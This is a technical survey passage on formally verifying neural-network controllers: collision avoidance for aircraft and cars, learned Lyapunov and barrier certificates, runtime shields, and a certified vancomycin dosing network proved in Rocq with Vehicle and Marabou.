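NCubeV took 47 to 300 seconds for each cruise-control network, depending on the network and on how closely the lines followed the curves. It found that the larger network, with 256 ReLUs, produced unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs. The researchers then trained this network further, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions with counterexamples. After two rounds, unsafe actions remained only for gaps of at most 0.08 and relative speeds between −2 and 0.1. An emergency brake can handle these states, and NCubeV proved the rest safe in 124 seconds.

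General-purpose SMT solvers failed on the same task. Z3 returned "unknown", and cvc5, MathSAT and dReal did not finish within 12 hours. Of four closed-loop tools tested on a smaller task with 0.009% of the states, only NNV produced a result, taking 711 seconds to cover 0.1 seconds of driving.

The example is less realistic than these results suggest because of its physical parameters. Teuber and colleagues set both maximum braking and maximum acceleration to 100, which is about ten times the acceleration of gravity if the units are metres and seconds.

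### The VCAS networks

A VCAS network receives the relative height of the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, and the time τ until they could collide. It chooses among nine advisories:

- clear of conflict (COC)
- do not climb (DNC) and do not descend (DND)
- descend or climb at 1,500 ft/min or more (DES1500, CL1500)
- strengthen the descent or climb to 1,500 ft/min or more (SDES1500, SCL1500)
- strengthen the descent or climb to 2,500 ft/min or more (SDES2500, SCL2500)

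As in ACAS Xu, the previous advisory determines which network is used. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs each, 270 in total. The bad state is again a near mid-air collision, but here the aircraft must be within 100 ft vertically as well as 500 ft horizontally.

The envelope comes from a safety proof that Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and co-authors published in 2017. They had also shown that the original proposal for ACAS X was unsafe. The envelope permits an advisory only if a pilot who follows it will avoid a collision without any further advisory. In the model, the pilot must accelerate at no less than a quarter of gravity, or a third for "strengthen" advisories, until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed.

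For example, suppose both aircraft fly level at the same altitude, the advisory is CL1500 and the pilot reacts immediately. The slowest permitted response reaches 25 ft/s after 3.1 s, by which time the aircraft has climbed 39 ft. The remaining 61 ft take another 2.4 s. The advisory is therefore safe only if it comes at least about 5.6 s before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation.

Teuber and colleagues analysed encounters in which the intruder flies level, covering relative heights up to 8,000 ft, ownship vertical speeds up to 100 ft/s and values of τ from 6 to 40 s. The queries contained up to 112 different constraints. The eight analyses took about 28 hours in total on a laptop processor.

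| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with counterexamples | Hours to first counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNC | safe | 0.35 | – | – |
| DND | safe | 0.28 | – | – |
| DES1500 | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| CL1500 | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| SDES1500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| SCL1500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| SDES2500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
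| SCL2500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

The proof for DNC needed the exact check because the linear constraints alone produced spurious counterexamples. This implies that hand-made linear approximations of the safe regions, which an earlier analysis of VCAS relied on, are not enough for a proof.

In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more and then to descend at least that fast. A near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. Late reversals are dangerous because the aircraft must first cancel its climb. Suppose the ownship is at the intruder's altitude and climbing at 25 ft/s (1,500 ft/min). If it continues, it will be 150 ft above the intruder after six seconds. If it reverses at a third of gravity, it needs 4.7 s to reach a descent of 25 ft/s, and by then it is back at its original altitude. In the remaining 1.3 s it gets only 33 ft below the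 intruder.

The two "safe" results are limited in scope. The analysis ignores COC advisories, as Jeannin and co-authors had done, so it doesn't detect missing alerts, and a network that always output COC would pass. Each result also covers only one network. If the DNC network outputs a climb advisory, the next decision comes from the CL1500 network, which is unsafe. Guaranteeing safety for a whole encounter with changing advisories would require a proof for every network that could be used.

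Another restriction is that the intruder must fly level. When the researchers let it climb or descend, a non-exhaustive search found collisions even after DNC and DND advisories. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) belongs to a line of work that treats encounters as games, which suits intruders that make their own decisions.

### Who supplied the assertions

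The VCAS proofs rest on the following assertions and modelling choices:

| Assertion or choice | Source |
|---|---|
| Equations of motion, and the speed and acceleration each advisory requires | Jeannin and co-authors |
| Definition of a near mid-air collision | aviation practice |
| Envelope: when an advisory is safe | Jeannin and co-authors |
| Loop invariant | Jeannin and co-authors |
| Bounds on height, speed and τ | input range of the networks |
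| Level flight of the intruder | Teuber and colleagues |
| Exemption of COC | Teuber and colleagues, following Jeannin and co-authors |

Software derived the rest, including the monitor, the linear constraints and the tiles, so Teuber and colleagues wrote almost none of the difficult assertions themselves. For a plant without a published envelope, they suggest proving a new one in KeYmaera X or generating one with the program CESAR.

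*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) describes how Jeannin and co-authors wrote the envelope's safety condition in two forms. The implicit form requires the aircraft to stay far enough apart at all future times on every permitted path. It is easy to understand and has a simpler safety proof, but its quantifiers make it slow to evaluate. The explicit form distinguishes many cases but contains no quantifiers, so an aircraft's computer can evaluate it quickly.

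Jeannin and co-authors proved the two forms equivalent under assumptions such as some constants not being negative. Because of these assumptions, KeYmaera X could not directly replace one form with the other inside the safety theorem, and transferring the proof by hand took more than 200 tactics. Prebet and Platzer extended the prover to make such replacements wherever the assumptions hold, which reduced the transfer to 16 tactics. Revising an existing proof therefore takes less work, but someone still has to find the explicit form and prove the equivalence.

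### A front car that may brake

In their 2025 highway study, Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to a harder version of car following, in which the front car can brake at any time. The invariant must then compare the two cars' stopping distances. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, the rear car can rely on braking at 5 m/s², and the front car may brake at 8 m/s². The rear car needs 90 m to stop and the front car about 56 m, so the gap must exceed 34 m. The invariant for a front car at constant speed would allow any positive gap here, because the closing speed is zero.

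A network verifier could not use the monitor directly because it contained variables for clocks and the cars' current accelerations, which the network does not receive as inputs. The researchers proved in KeYmaera X that a shorter formula without these variables is equivalent to the monitor under stated assumptions about the surrounding software. The script for this proof was the longest of their eight.

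Neither of their two networks passed the check. The small network had 11,059 unsafe regions. The other was trained with the simulator's standard traffic, and NCubeV returned 14,917 unsafe regions for it after 3.6 hours. Simulations started from the second network's regions produced 538 crashes in standard traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. Teuber and colleagues describe the shortage of safe networks as the current bottleneck for further case studies.

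### Overriding an unsafe network

The monitor formula can also serve as an output filter while the system runs, replacing any action for which the formula is false. Prebet and colleagues compare two ways of choosing the replacement. VeriPhy switches to a fixed fallback, such as braking. Many networks rank all the available actions, so Justified Speculative Control, a form of shielding, takes the highest-ranked action that the monitor permits.

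They tested both forms of override, the shield and the version with the fixed fallback, on the network trained in standard traffic. The front car made emergency stops, and the rear car could brake only with the minimum guaranteed force. All runs started inside the invariant. With the network alone, the rear car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With either override it never crashed, and the average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. The car occasionally coasted under the shield but never under the version with the fixed fallback.

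An override treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks of any size and with any activation function. It evaluates the formula only for the current state, which is far easier than proving it for all states. The explicit envelope could in principle be used to override the six unsafe VCAS networks, provided that a safe advisory is available whenever the override rejects the network's choice.

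Proving safety in advance is useful where no fallback exists or where engineers want to run the network without supervision. Attempting the proof also reveals faults that simulations miss, and engineers can retrain the network on them before deployment. An override leaves these faults in place and can make the system behave quite differently from the trained network.

Both methods depend on the same envelope and plant model. Justified Speculative Control normally includes a second monitor, which checks whether the surroundings behave as the plant model predicts and suspends the shield if they do not. The highway simulator differed from the model so often that this monitor would have turned the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore replaced it with a simpler test of whether the state lies inside the invariant. They also had to loosen the speed limits in that test because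 the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the specified range.

For some controlled systems, neither method has an envelope to start from. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) concerns a drone modelled on the gliding seed of *Alsomitra*. The drone's network acts every 0.5 s and should keep it on a target path for unlimited time. The researchers judged the drone's dynamics too complex for tools such as KeYmaera X, so they verified two simpler properties, one that leaves out the overall dynamics and one that requires the drone to reach a region around the path within a fixed time.

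## Stability proofs that use learned Lyapunov functions

The VCAS proofs relied on an envelope that specialists had worked out by hand. When nobody has done this for a plant, engineers can try to learn the key assertion instead. For stability, that assertion is a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that decreases at every step until the system settles at its target state x*. V can be a neural network trained together with the controller. Training does not guarantee that V decreases everywhere, so a verifier has to prove that it does.

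### The Lyapunov conditions

For a loop that moves from state x to state x′ in one step, the conditions on a set of states S are:

1. V(x*) = 0
2. V(x) > 0 for every other state x in S
3. V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S

Here κ is a constant between 0 and 1. After k steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value, so with κ = 0.1 it falls below 1% of that value within 44 steps. Since V is zero only at x*, the state approaches x*.

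This argument fails if the state leaves S, because the conditions constrain V only inside S. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN need a box B as input, but a box is often a poor choice for S. A pendulum whose angle is at the edge of the box and still growing will leave the box, whatever its motor does.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore let S contain only those states of B at which V(x) < ρ, for some threshold ρ. Such a set is a sublevel set of V, here cut off at the edges of the box. If V decreases, it is still below ρ after the step, so the state can leave S only by leaving B. Conditions 1 and 2 hold by design, and the verifier has to prove one statement:

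for all x in B: V(x) ≥ ρ, or (V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ is in B)

S is then an inductive invariant, and the system converges to x* from every state in S. S is therefore a certified part of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the system converges to x*.

Earlier methods required V to decrease on the whole box and then certified the largest sublevel set that fit inside it. Yang and colleagues show the difference on a plant with two state variables, x′ = x + 0.1u, with the controller u = −x and V(x) = x₁² + x₂². Each step multiplies the state by 0.9 and V by 0.81. If the box B is the square [−1, 1]², the new condition certifies all of it, while the old method certifies only the circle of radius 1, which has 79% of the area. On a quadrotor, the old requirement could not be met because a search always found states in the box where V increased.

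### Barrier certificates

A system that only has to avoid bad states, and need not settle anywhere, requires less. A barrier certificate is a function h that satisfies:

1. h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state
2. h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state
3. h(x′) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) whenever h(x) ≥ 0, with α between 0 and 1

By the last condition, h can shrink but never become negative. Li and colleagues treat the continuous-time version, in which a limit on the rate of change replaces condition 3:

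∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α h(x)

Here f is the rate of change of the state, π is the controller, and α can be any positive number.

For the two cars, the reserve d − c²/(2B), where B is the braking limit, can serve as h while the gap is closing. The reserve changes at the rate −c(1 + a/B), so the condition requires c(1 + a/B) to be at most α times the reserve. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, with a reserve of 2 m, B = 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the rear car must brake at 4.5 m/s² or more. Full braking satisfies the condition in every state.

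A control barrier function is a weaker certificate because it guarantees only that at least one permitted action satisfies the condition in each state, not that the network chooses such an action. An override needs this guarantee because it must always have a safe action available. If the rate of change depends linearly on the action and the permitted actions form a set with flat sides, the verifier needs to check only the corners of that set.

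### Training on counterexamples

Training needs a number that measures how badly a state x violates the Lyapunov statement. Yang and colleagues use

violation(x) = min( ρ − V(x), ReLU(V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + c₀ H(x′) )

where H(x′) measures how far the next state lies outside the box and c₀ is a positive weight. The violation is positive exactly when x is a counterexample, meaning that x lies in S but V decreases too little or the next state leaves the box. The procedure is:

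1. Pick random states in the box and move each one in the direction in which the violation grows fastest.
2. Add the resulting states to a growing list of counterexamples.
3. Adjust the weights of V and the controller to reduce the violation over the whole list.
4. Repeat until the search finds no more counterexamples.
5. Run the verifier, and find the largest ρ for which the proof succeeds by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.

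Researchers call this approach counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao used an SMT solver to find the counterexamples, which meant running a slow verifier throughout training. Yang and colleagues' gradient search is fast but can miss counterexamples. They found it good enough to guide training, so they could leave verification until the end.

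Training also has to reward a large region. Otherwise V could exceed ρ almost everywhere, which would leave S nearly empty and the statement trivially true. Yang and colleagues therefore choose states that S should cover and add a penalty where V is too high. They use a classical linear controller to help choose the first of these states, and they start with a small box that they gradually enlarge.

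### Wrong candidates and faulty checks

If V is badly trained, the assertion that it is a Lyapunov function is false, and a sound verifier will not prove it. The engineers lose time but do not get a false guarantee, so training can use random sampling or any other heuristic. People still have to choose the box, the plant model and κ, but nobody has to understand why the learned V works.

The form of V can guarantee some of the conditions in advance. One of Yang and colleagues' two forms is

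V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

where φ is a network, R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. This V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights are. The other form is quadratic and has the same property.

These proofs depend on the checking code being correct. In 2023, Wu and co-authors reported a verified controller for PVTOL, a model of a drone that takes off and lands vertically, with six state variables. Their check was meant to skip only the states near the target, where all six variables are below 0.1 in absolute value. Yang and colleagues found that the code compared the smallest absolute value with 0.1 instead of the largest, so it skipped every state in which any one variable was below 0.1 in absolute value. If each variable ranges from −1 to 1, this leaves 47% of the volume unchecked.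 After Wu and co-authors corrected the code, training no longer succeeded on this system.

### The neighbourhood of the target

Checks often skip the states near the target because V and its decrease both shrink to zero there, so even a tiny error in the bounds is too large. For the loop x′ = 0.9x with V(x) = x² and κ = 0.1, the verifier has to show that 0.81x² − 0.9x² is never positive. On the interval from −r to r, the first term is at most 0.81r² and the second is at least 0, so bounding them separately gives an upper bound of 0.81r² on the difference, although the true maximum is 0. Halving the interval reduces the bound to a quarter, but it stays positive no matter how many times the interval is halved.

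Splitting the box at the target helps when V is piecewise linear. For example, with V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.05, the difference on the interval from 0 to r is exactly −0.05x, so linear bounds reproduce it without error. Yang and colleagues modified α,β-CROWN to favour such splits.

Another remedy is to allow a small tolerance. In an example by Li and colleagues, κ is 0.1 and the verifier accepts V(x′) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. The proof then shows that V settles at or below 10⁻⁵, so the system gets very close to the target but may not converge to it.

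For continuous time, Li and colleagues do not require V to decrease where it is below a small threshold c₁. If V decreases wherever its value is between c₁ and a larger threshold c₂, and the motion never points out of the box, then every trajectory that starts with V below c₂ enters the set where V is below c₁ in finite time and stays there. Proving convergence within that set requires a separate argument, such as a linear approximation of the loop near the target.

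### A pendulum, a vehicle and a quadrotor

Yang and colleagues trained and verified controllers for three systems: a pendulum that a motor has to swing upright, a vehicle that has to follow a path, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has to hover. They also did this for versions of the pendulum and quadrotor in which the controller receives sensor readings instead of the full state. The pendulum's controller receives only the angle, and the quadrotor's receives distances along six lidar rays. In these versions, a second network, the observer, estimates the state, and the estimation errors count as additional state variables.

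In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) later measured the volumes of the certified regions by counting grid points. The table combines these volumes with the network sizes and times that Yang and colleagues report.

| System | State variables | Controller layers | Lyapunov function | Certified volume | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
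| Pendulum | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | network: 16, 16, 8 | 239 | 33 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | network: 16, 16, 8 | 18.3 | 39 s |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 8, 8, 8 | quadratic | 6.26 | 94 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 8, 8 | quadratic | 3.29 | 1.1 h |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8, 8 | quadratic | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.9 h |

The networks are tiny, with at most 32 neurons in a controller, while the cruise-control networks of Teuber and colleagues had 128 or 256. Verification time depends mainly on the number of state variables.

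For the pendulum, the box covers angles and angular velocities up to 12 in either direction, and the certified region fills 41% of it. For path tracking the share is 51%. For the lidar quadrotor it is 0.0007%, but this figure exaggerates how small the region is, because in eight dimensions a box with 23% of the full width in each direction fills the same share.

The pendulum in the first row is an easy problem because its motor can exert about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. In the version where the controller receives only the angle, the motor is much weaker and cannot hold the pendulum still at more than about 19 degrees from upright.

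On the two systems with two state variables, the regions Yang and colleagues certified contain those certified by Chang, Roohi and Gao's SMT-based method. Chang, Roohi and Gao searched only within circles of radius 6 for the pendulum and 1.5 for path tracking, so their certified areas cannot exceed 113 and 7.1. Yang and colleagues' areas are more than twice as large, partly because they chose to search larger boxes. They report that the SMT-based method had difficulty with systems of more than two state variables.

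They compared running times only with Wu and co-authors' verifier, which uses mixed-integer programming. Both tools checked controllers trained with Wu and co-authors' method. α,β-CROWN was slower on the pendulum, taking 11.3 s against the older verifier's 7.8 s, but faster on larger systems. It took 129 s against 448 s on a cart-pole with four state variables, and 217 s against 1,935 s on PVTOL, where both tools checked the region from the faulty code.

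### Training a controller to be easier to verify

A controller can have no counterexamples and still be hard to verify. The verifier works with bounds over whole regions, and training on single states does nothing to keep these bounds tight. Yang and colleagues discourage large weights, which indirectly helps keep the bounds tight. Shi and colleagues instead train on the bounds directly.

Their method, CT-BaB, divides the box into parts. For each part, bound propagation gives an upper limit on the violation, and training adjusts the weights to push this limit below zero. Training can do this because the limit is computed from the weights with operations that have gradients. After each pass through the data, the method halves every part whose limit is still positive, along the direction expected to give the lowest loss. For the quadrotor, the number of parts grew from 46,336 to 29 million.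 By the end of training, 95.6% of them were proved, and the verifier split the rest further.

| System | Certified volume | Verification time | Parts visited by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 505 | 1.8 s | 12 |
| Path tracking | 20.8 | 3.0 s | 60,079 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 12.2 | 5.3 s | 134,187 |
| Quadrotor | 54.4 | 49 s | 154 million |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 h | 2.7 billion |

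The certified region for the lidar quadrotor has 164 times the volume of Yang and colleagues', which corresponds to being about 1.9 times as wide in each of the eight directions. The method also succeeded on PVTOL, where the corrected version of the earlier method had failed. The volume comparison is inexact for the quadrotor with full state information and for the pendulum whose controller measures only the angle, because the two papers list different boxes for these systems.

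The times in the table also reflect a second improvement, in which the verifier starts from the parts of the box that training has already created. When it started from the whole box, it did not finish verifying the lidar quadrotor in 12 hours. This method lengthens training on many of the smaller systems, but training for the lidar quadrotor took only two hours and the total time fell.

Clip-and-Verify reduces the verifier's work. Suppose the verifier has to prove that F(x) is positive for x between 0 and 1, and bound propagation gives F(x) ≥ 2x − 0.5. This bound proves the claim for every x above 0.25, so clipping leaves only the interval from 0 to 0.25 to check. Ordinary branch and bound would discard the bound and split the original interval at 0.5. Clip-and-Verify also uses such linear constraints to tighten the bounds on neurons inside the network. In the 2025 competition report by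 Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team says that Clip-and-Verify can cut both problem size and running time by over 50% on neural Lyapunov functions.

Most of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Huan Zhang, who leads the α,β-CROWN team, co-wrote the papers by Yang and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues report a factor of 5 gain from certified training on the quadrotor, while Shi and colleagues report a factor of 80 for full state information, which includes the gain from reusing the training parts.

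### Contraction metrics

A Lyapunov function describes convergence to one chosen state. Contraction means that any two trajectories approach each other, which is useful when the target moves or disturbances push the system off course. In the loop x′ = 0.9x, for example, the distance between two trajectories shrinks by 10% at each step.

Ordinary distance may grow for a while even in a well-behaved system, so engineers look for a better way to measure it. A contraction metric M assigns to each state x a matrix M(x), which gives a small displacement δ the squared length δᵀM(x)δ. If g(x) is the next state, the loop is contracting when some factor q below 1 satisfies

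(g(x + δ) − g(x))ᵀ M(g(x)) (g(x + δ) − g(x)) ≤ q² δᵀM(x)δ

for all states x in an invariant set and all small δ. M can be a network, trained and checked like V. But the verifier must now cover all combinations of x and δ, which doubles the number of input variables.

*Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) uses a check that needs less computation. It applies to continuous time, where contraction requires a certain symmetric matrix A(x) to have no positive eigenvalue at any state x. Interval arithmetic bounds every entry of A(x) over a box of states. The method then builds a single matrix G from the largest possible values of the diagonal entries and the largest possible absolute values of the entries off the diagonal. If G has no positive eigenvalue, neither does A(x) anywhere in the box. If the check fails, the method halves the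 box along every dimension and repeats the check on each piece.

The check can fail even when the interval bounds are exact. A 3 × 3 matrix with −1.5 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere has a largest eigenvalue of −0.5, but replacing each −1 with its absolute value raises the largest eigenvalue to 0.5. This cannot happen with two state variables, because the sign of the single off-diagonal value does not affect the eigenvalues. Davydov's only experiment does not test this weakness, because it uses an inverted pendulum with two state variables.

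In that experiment, the controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons and the metric network had two of 32. After 20,000 training passes, the check succeeded on a box of states with angles up to 160 degrees and angular velocities up to 5.33 rad/s in either direction. This does not prove that all trajectories from the box converge, because a pendulum at 160 degrees that is still falling leaves the box immediately. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by first proving that a sublevel set of a Lyapunov function is invariant and then checking contraction inside it. Davydov's derivation also sets the required contraction rate to zero, so the check shows only that distances between trajectories do not grow.

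### Dimensions, starting states and the plant model

As in the fixed-horizon analyses, splitting the state space takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. A uniform grid with 20 intervals per variable has 64 million parts for the quadrotor with six variables and 26 billion for the lidar version with eight. Adaptive splitting needs fewer parts, but the verifier still visited 2.7 billion for the lidar quadrotor. Shi and colleagues suggest that training could split on neurons as well as state variables, though they have not tried this.

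The proofs guarantee convergence only for trajectories that start in the certified region. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the lidar quadrotor also recovered from most starting states in the rest of the box, but without a proof. An engineer who relies on the guarantee has to ensure that any earlier controller, such as a take-off routine, brings the system into the certified region before handing over. Trajectories that start there also never leave the box, which provides some safety as well as stability. The lidar quadrotor is meant to fly one metre above the ground, and its box lets the height vary by only 0.1 m, so within the model it cannot hit the ground.

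All these experiments assume known equations of motion. Li and colleagues show how to allow for bounded disturbances by weakening the decrease condition to

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

where w is the disturbance and ψ(w) is at most ν. The region remains invariant if ν ≤ κρ, so with κ = 0.1 a disturbance may add up to a tenth of the threshold at every step. The state then stays in the region but may never settle at the target. Each component of the disturbance is also one more input for the verifier to split.

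Yang and colleagues' proofs with sensors do not include such disturbances. They allow the observer to start with a wrong estimate of the state, but they assume that every sensor reading is exact. For the quadrotor, this means the lidar always returns the true distance to perfectly flat ground, up to its range of 5 m.

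## A certified vancomycin dosing controller

A developer without a published envelope can derive the assertions from the plant's equations. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vancomycert* for a neural network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. They proved, for a simplified model of the patient, that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a set limit, however long the treatment lasts.

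Hospitals use vancomycin to treat severe infections with Gram-positive bacteria, such as staphylococci. Too high a concentration can permanently damage the kidneys, and too low a one can let the infection continue. The safe range is narrow, and patients differ in how quickly they clear the drug. Sirman and colleagues cite a study in which 31.7% of patients suffered kidney damage from vancomycin.

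### The patient model and the network

The plant is a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. After a patient swallows a dose D, the concentration at time t is

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates it, and V is the volume. The concentration rises to a peak at the time t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. After several doses, the total concentration is the sum of each dose's contribution. This sum is exact in this model because absorption and elimination are proportional to the amount of drug present, although Sirman and colleagues describe it as an overestimate.

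The network takes the drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight as inputs, and outputs the next dose. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, a ReLU at the output, and 9,089 weights and biases in total. The training data came from a simulation of 50 patients over 24 days, in which a simple rule chose a dose every 12 hours. The researchers did not test how well the network treats patients, because they only wanted to show that a network can satisfy the safety property.

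### From the clinical requirement to one dose

The clinical requirement is that the total concentration never exceeds a limit C_safe. Network verifiers cannot check this directly, because it involves exponentials and unlimited time. Sirman and colleagues therefore looked for a condition on a single dose that implies it. If the concentration is c when the network f chooses a dose, they require

c + C(f(c), t*) ≤ C_safe

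This adds the peak of the new dose to the drug already in the blood. Since t* does not depend on the dose, the peak is proportional to the dose, and the condition is linear in c and f(c).

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same controller, gives a worked example with kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10, C_safe = 30 and 2 time units between doses. With these values, the effect of each dose peaks after 0.25 time units and raises the concentration by at most 0.0415 times the size of the dose. A patient with a concentration of 20 may therefore receive a dose of up to about 241.

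The condition is not enough if the next dose comes too soon. Suppose a patient with no drug in the blood receives a dose of 700, which by itself produces a peak concentration of 29. After 0.05 time units the concentration is only 12.9, so the condition would allow a second dose of 412. Together the two doses would raise the concentration to almost 46.

The proof therefore also assumes that at least t* passes between doses. Every earlier dose is then past its peak when the network chooses the next one, so the drug already in the blood can only decline. If the concentration is within the limit at that moment, it stays within the limit until the next dose. Induction extends this to any number of doses.

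### Writing the property once

The researchers normalised every input to the network by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. If the mean concentration were 12 and the standard deviation 6, a concentration of 30 would enter the network as 3. A verifier works with these normalised numbers, but the proof about the patient concerns concentrations in clinical units.

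Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two. Developers usually write the same property three times, once each for the training software, the verifier and a proof assistant (an interactive prover like KeYmaera X). They then have to judge for themselves whether the three versions agree.

Vehicle is a specification language that addresses this problem. A developer writes the property once, in the terms of the problem, and includes the normalising function. For the patient in the example, the main property covers all inputs within these limits:

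- concentration c from 0 to 29.7
- temperature from 36.5 to 40 °C
- white blood cell count from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre
- age from 18 to 89 years
- weight from 50 to 100 kg

For every such input x, the network N must satisfy

c + 0.45 · (0.4150 − 0.3227) · N(normalise(x)) < 30

The factor 0.45 is kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)). The two numbers in brackets replace the exponentials at the peak, because Vehicle cannot express exponentials. The developer calculates upper and lower bounds for each exponential and uses the pair that overestimates the peak. The choice of pair depends on whether kₐ or kₑ is larger. Sirman and colleagues' explanation swaps the two cases, but their specification has them right.

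The limit is 29.7 rather than 30 because Marabou, the network verifier, cannot handle strict inequalities. A counterexample to "at most 30" is a total above 30, but Marabou would have to include 30 in its search. It would then always return a harmless case, a patient at exactly 30 who receives no drug.

The researchers therefore split the property. Up to 99% of the limit, the total must stay strictly below 30. In the last 1%, the network's output must be below 0.001, which the proof treats as zero. The exported network always outputs slightly more than zero, so the proof applies only if the surrounding software rounds these small outputs to zero.

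### Three translations

For the verifier, Vehicle negates the property and rewrites it in terms of the network's inputs and output. With the mean and standard deviation assumed above, c becomes 12 + 6z, where z is the first input. Marabou then searches for an output y and a z between −2 and 2.95 that satisfy 6z + 0.0415y ≥ 18, with similar limits on the other four inputs. In slides, Daggitt (2026), lead author on both Vehicle papers, writes of such queries that "nobody wants to write these by hand".

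Vehicle turns the property into a training loss that measures how badly the network violates it. If the network prescribes 300 at a concentration of 20, the total peaks at about 32.5, so the penalty can be 2.5. Training reduces such penalties, but Marabou still has to check the finished network.

The third translation is a statement for a proof assistant. Sirman and colleagues used Rocq, which has extensive libraries for real numbers and derivatives. The network appears in Rocq only as an unspecified function with five inputs and one output. Proof assistants work poorly with a network's actual weights. According to the 2025 paper by Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons.

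If Marabou finds no counterexample, Vehicle can store the verdict with a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. Vehicle's manual page *Exporting a specification to an ITP* (interactive theorem prover, or proof assistant) describes two ways to bring the verdict into Rocq, neither of which repeats the network analysis. By default, the property becomes an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof. If the developer supplies the stored result, Rocq instead calls Vehicle to confirm the verdict and compare the hashes.

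### Who proved what

| Statement | Settled by |
|---|---|
| The constants are positive, and kₐ and kₑ differ | Vehicle, by inserting the numbers |
| The dose is safe up to 99% of the limit | Marabou |
| The output is below 0.001 in the last 1% | Marabou |
| The output is never negative | Marabou |
| The numerical bounds on the exponentials are correct | Rocq, with interval arithmetic |
| The two parts of the property imply the one-dose condition | people, in Rocq |
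| The one-dose condition implies safety after any number of doses | people, in Rocq |

The Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines and uses about 200 definitions and lemmas from existing libraries. The simplified specification in the companion paper has fewer than 70 lines. The researchers also had to extend Rocq's libraries with 939 lines about tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. They also proved that the larger of two differentiable functions is differentiable wherever the two have different values. They needed this result because the formula for the total concentration contains a maximum.

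Neither paper reports how long Marabou took or how many hours people spent on the proof, although Sirman and colleagues say that this kind of work takes significant time. The Rocq proof holds for all permitted values of kₐ, kₑ and V, so nobody has to repeat it for a new patient. Marabou needs numerical values for these constants, so it has to run again for each new set.

In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues also connect Vehicle to three other proof assistants: Agda, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Each translation took fewer than 1,000 lines in Vehicle's compiler, plus supporting libraries. They proved in all four systems that a car with a neural steering controller never leaves a straight road in a shifting crosswind.

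They believe the vancomycin proof is the first in a general-purpose proof assistant to show that a neural network controlling a continuous-time plant is safe for unlimited time. For VerSAILLE, Teuber and colleagues had used a pen-and-paper argument to combine the network verifier's result with the KeYmaera X proof.

### The patient model

The proof assumes that the patient model is correct. That model describes an oral drug, but doctors normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs little of it. *Alqahtani 2018 vancomycin*, a page from the drug-modelling software package nlmixr2, describes a clinical model with two compartments and an intravenous infusion. In that model, drug clearance depends on patients' kidney function and the albumin in their blood. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models exist and say they chose the simple one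 to keep the proof manageable.

The constants must also be right for the individual patient. If the true volume is 8 instead of 10, the concentration after every dose peaks 25% higher than the proof assumes. The simulation that produced the training data varies the volume with age and weight, but the verified property uses one fixed volume, because a variable volume would make it nonlinear. The elimination rate is also fixed, although kidney damage during treatment would slow elimination.

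The model assumes that the network receives the exact concentration. If a laboratory result is 2 units too low, the true concentration can exceed the limit by 2 units. Assertions can allow for such errors. For example, the proof about the car in a crosswind allows for sensor errors of up to 0.25 units.

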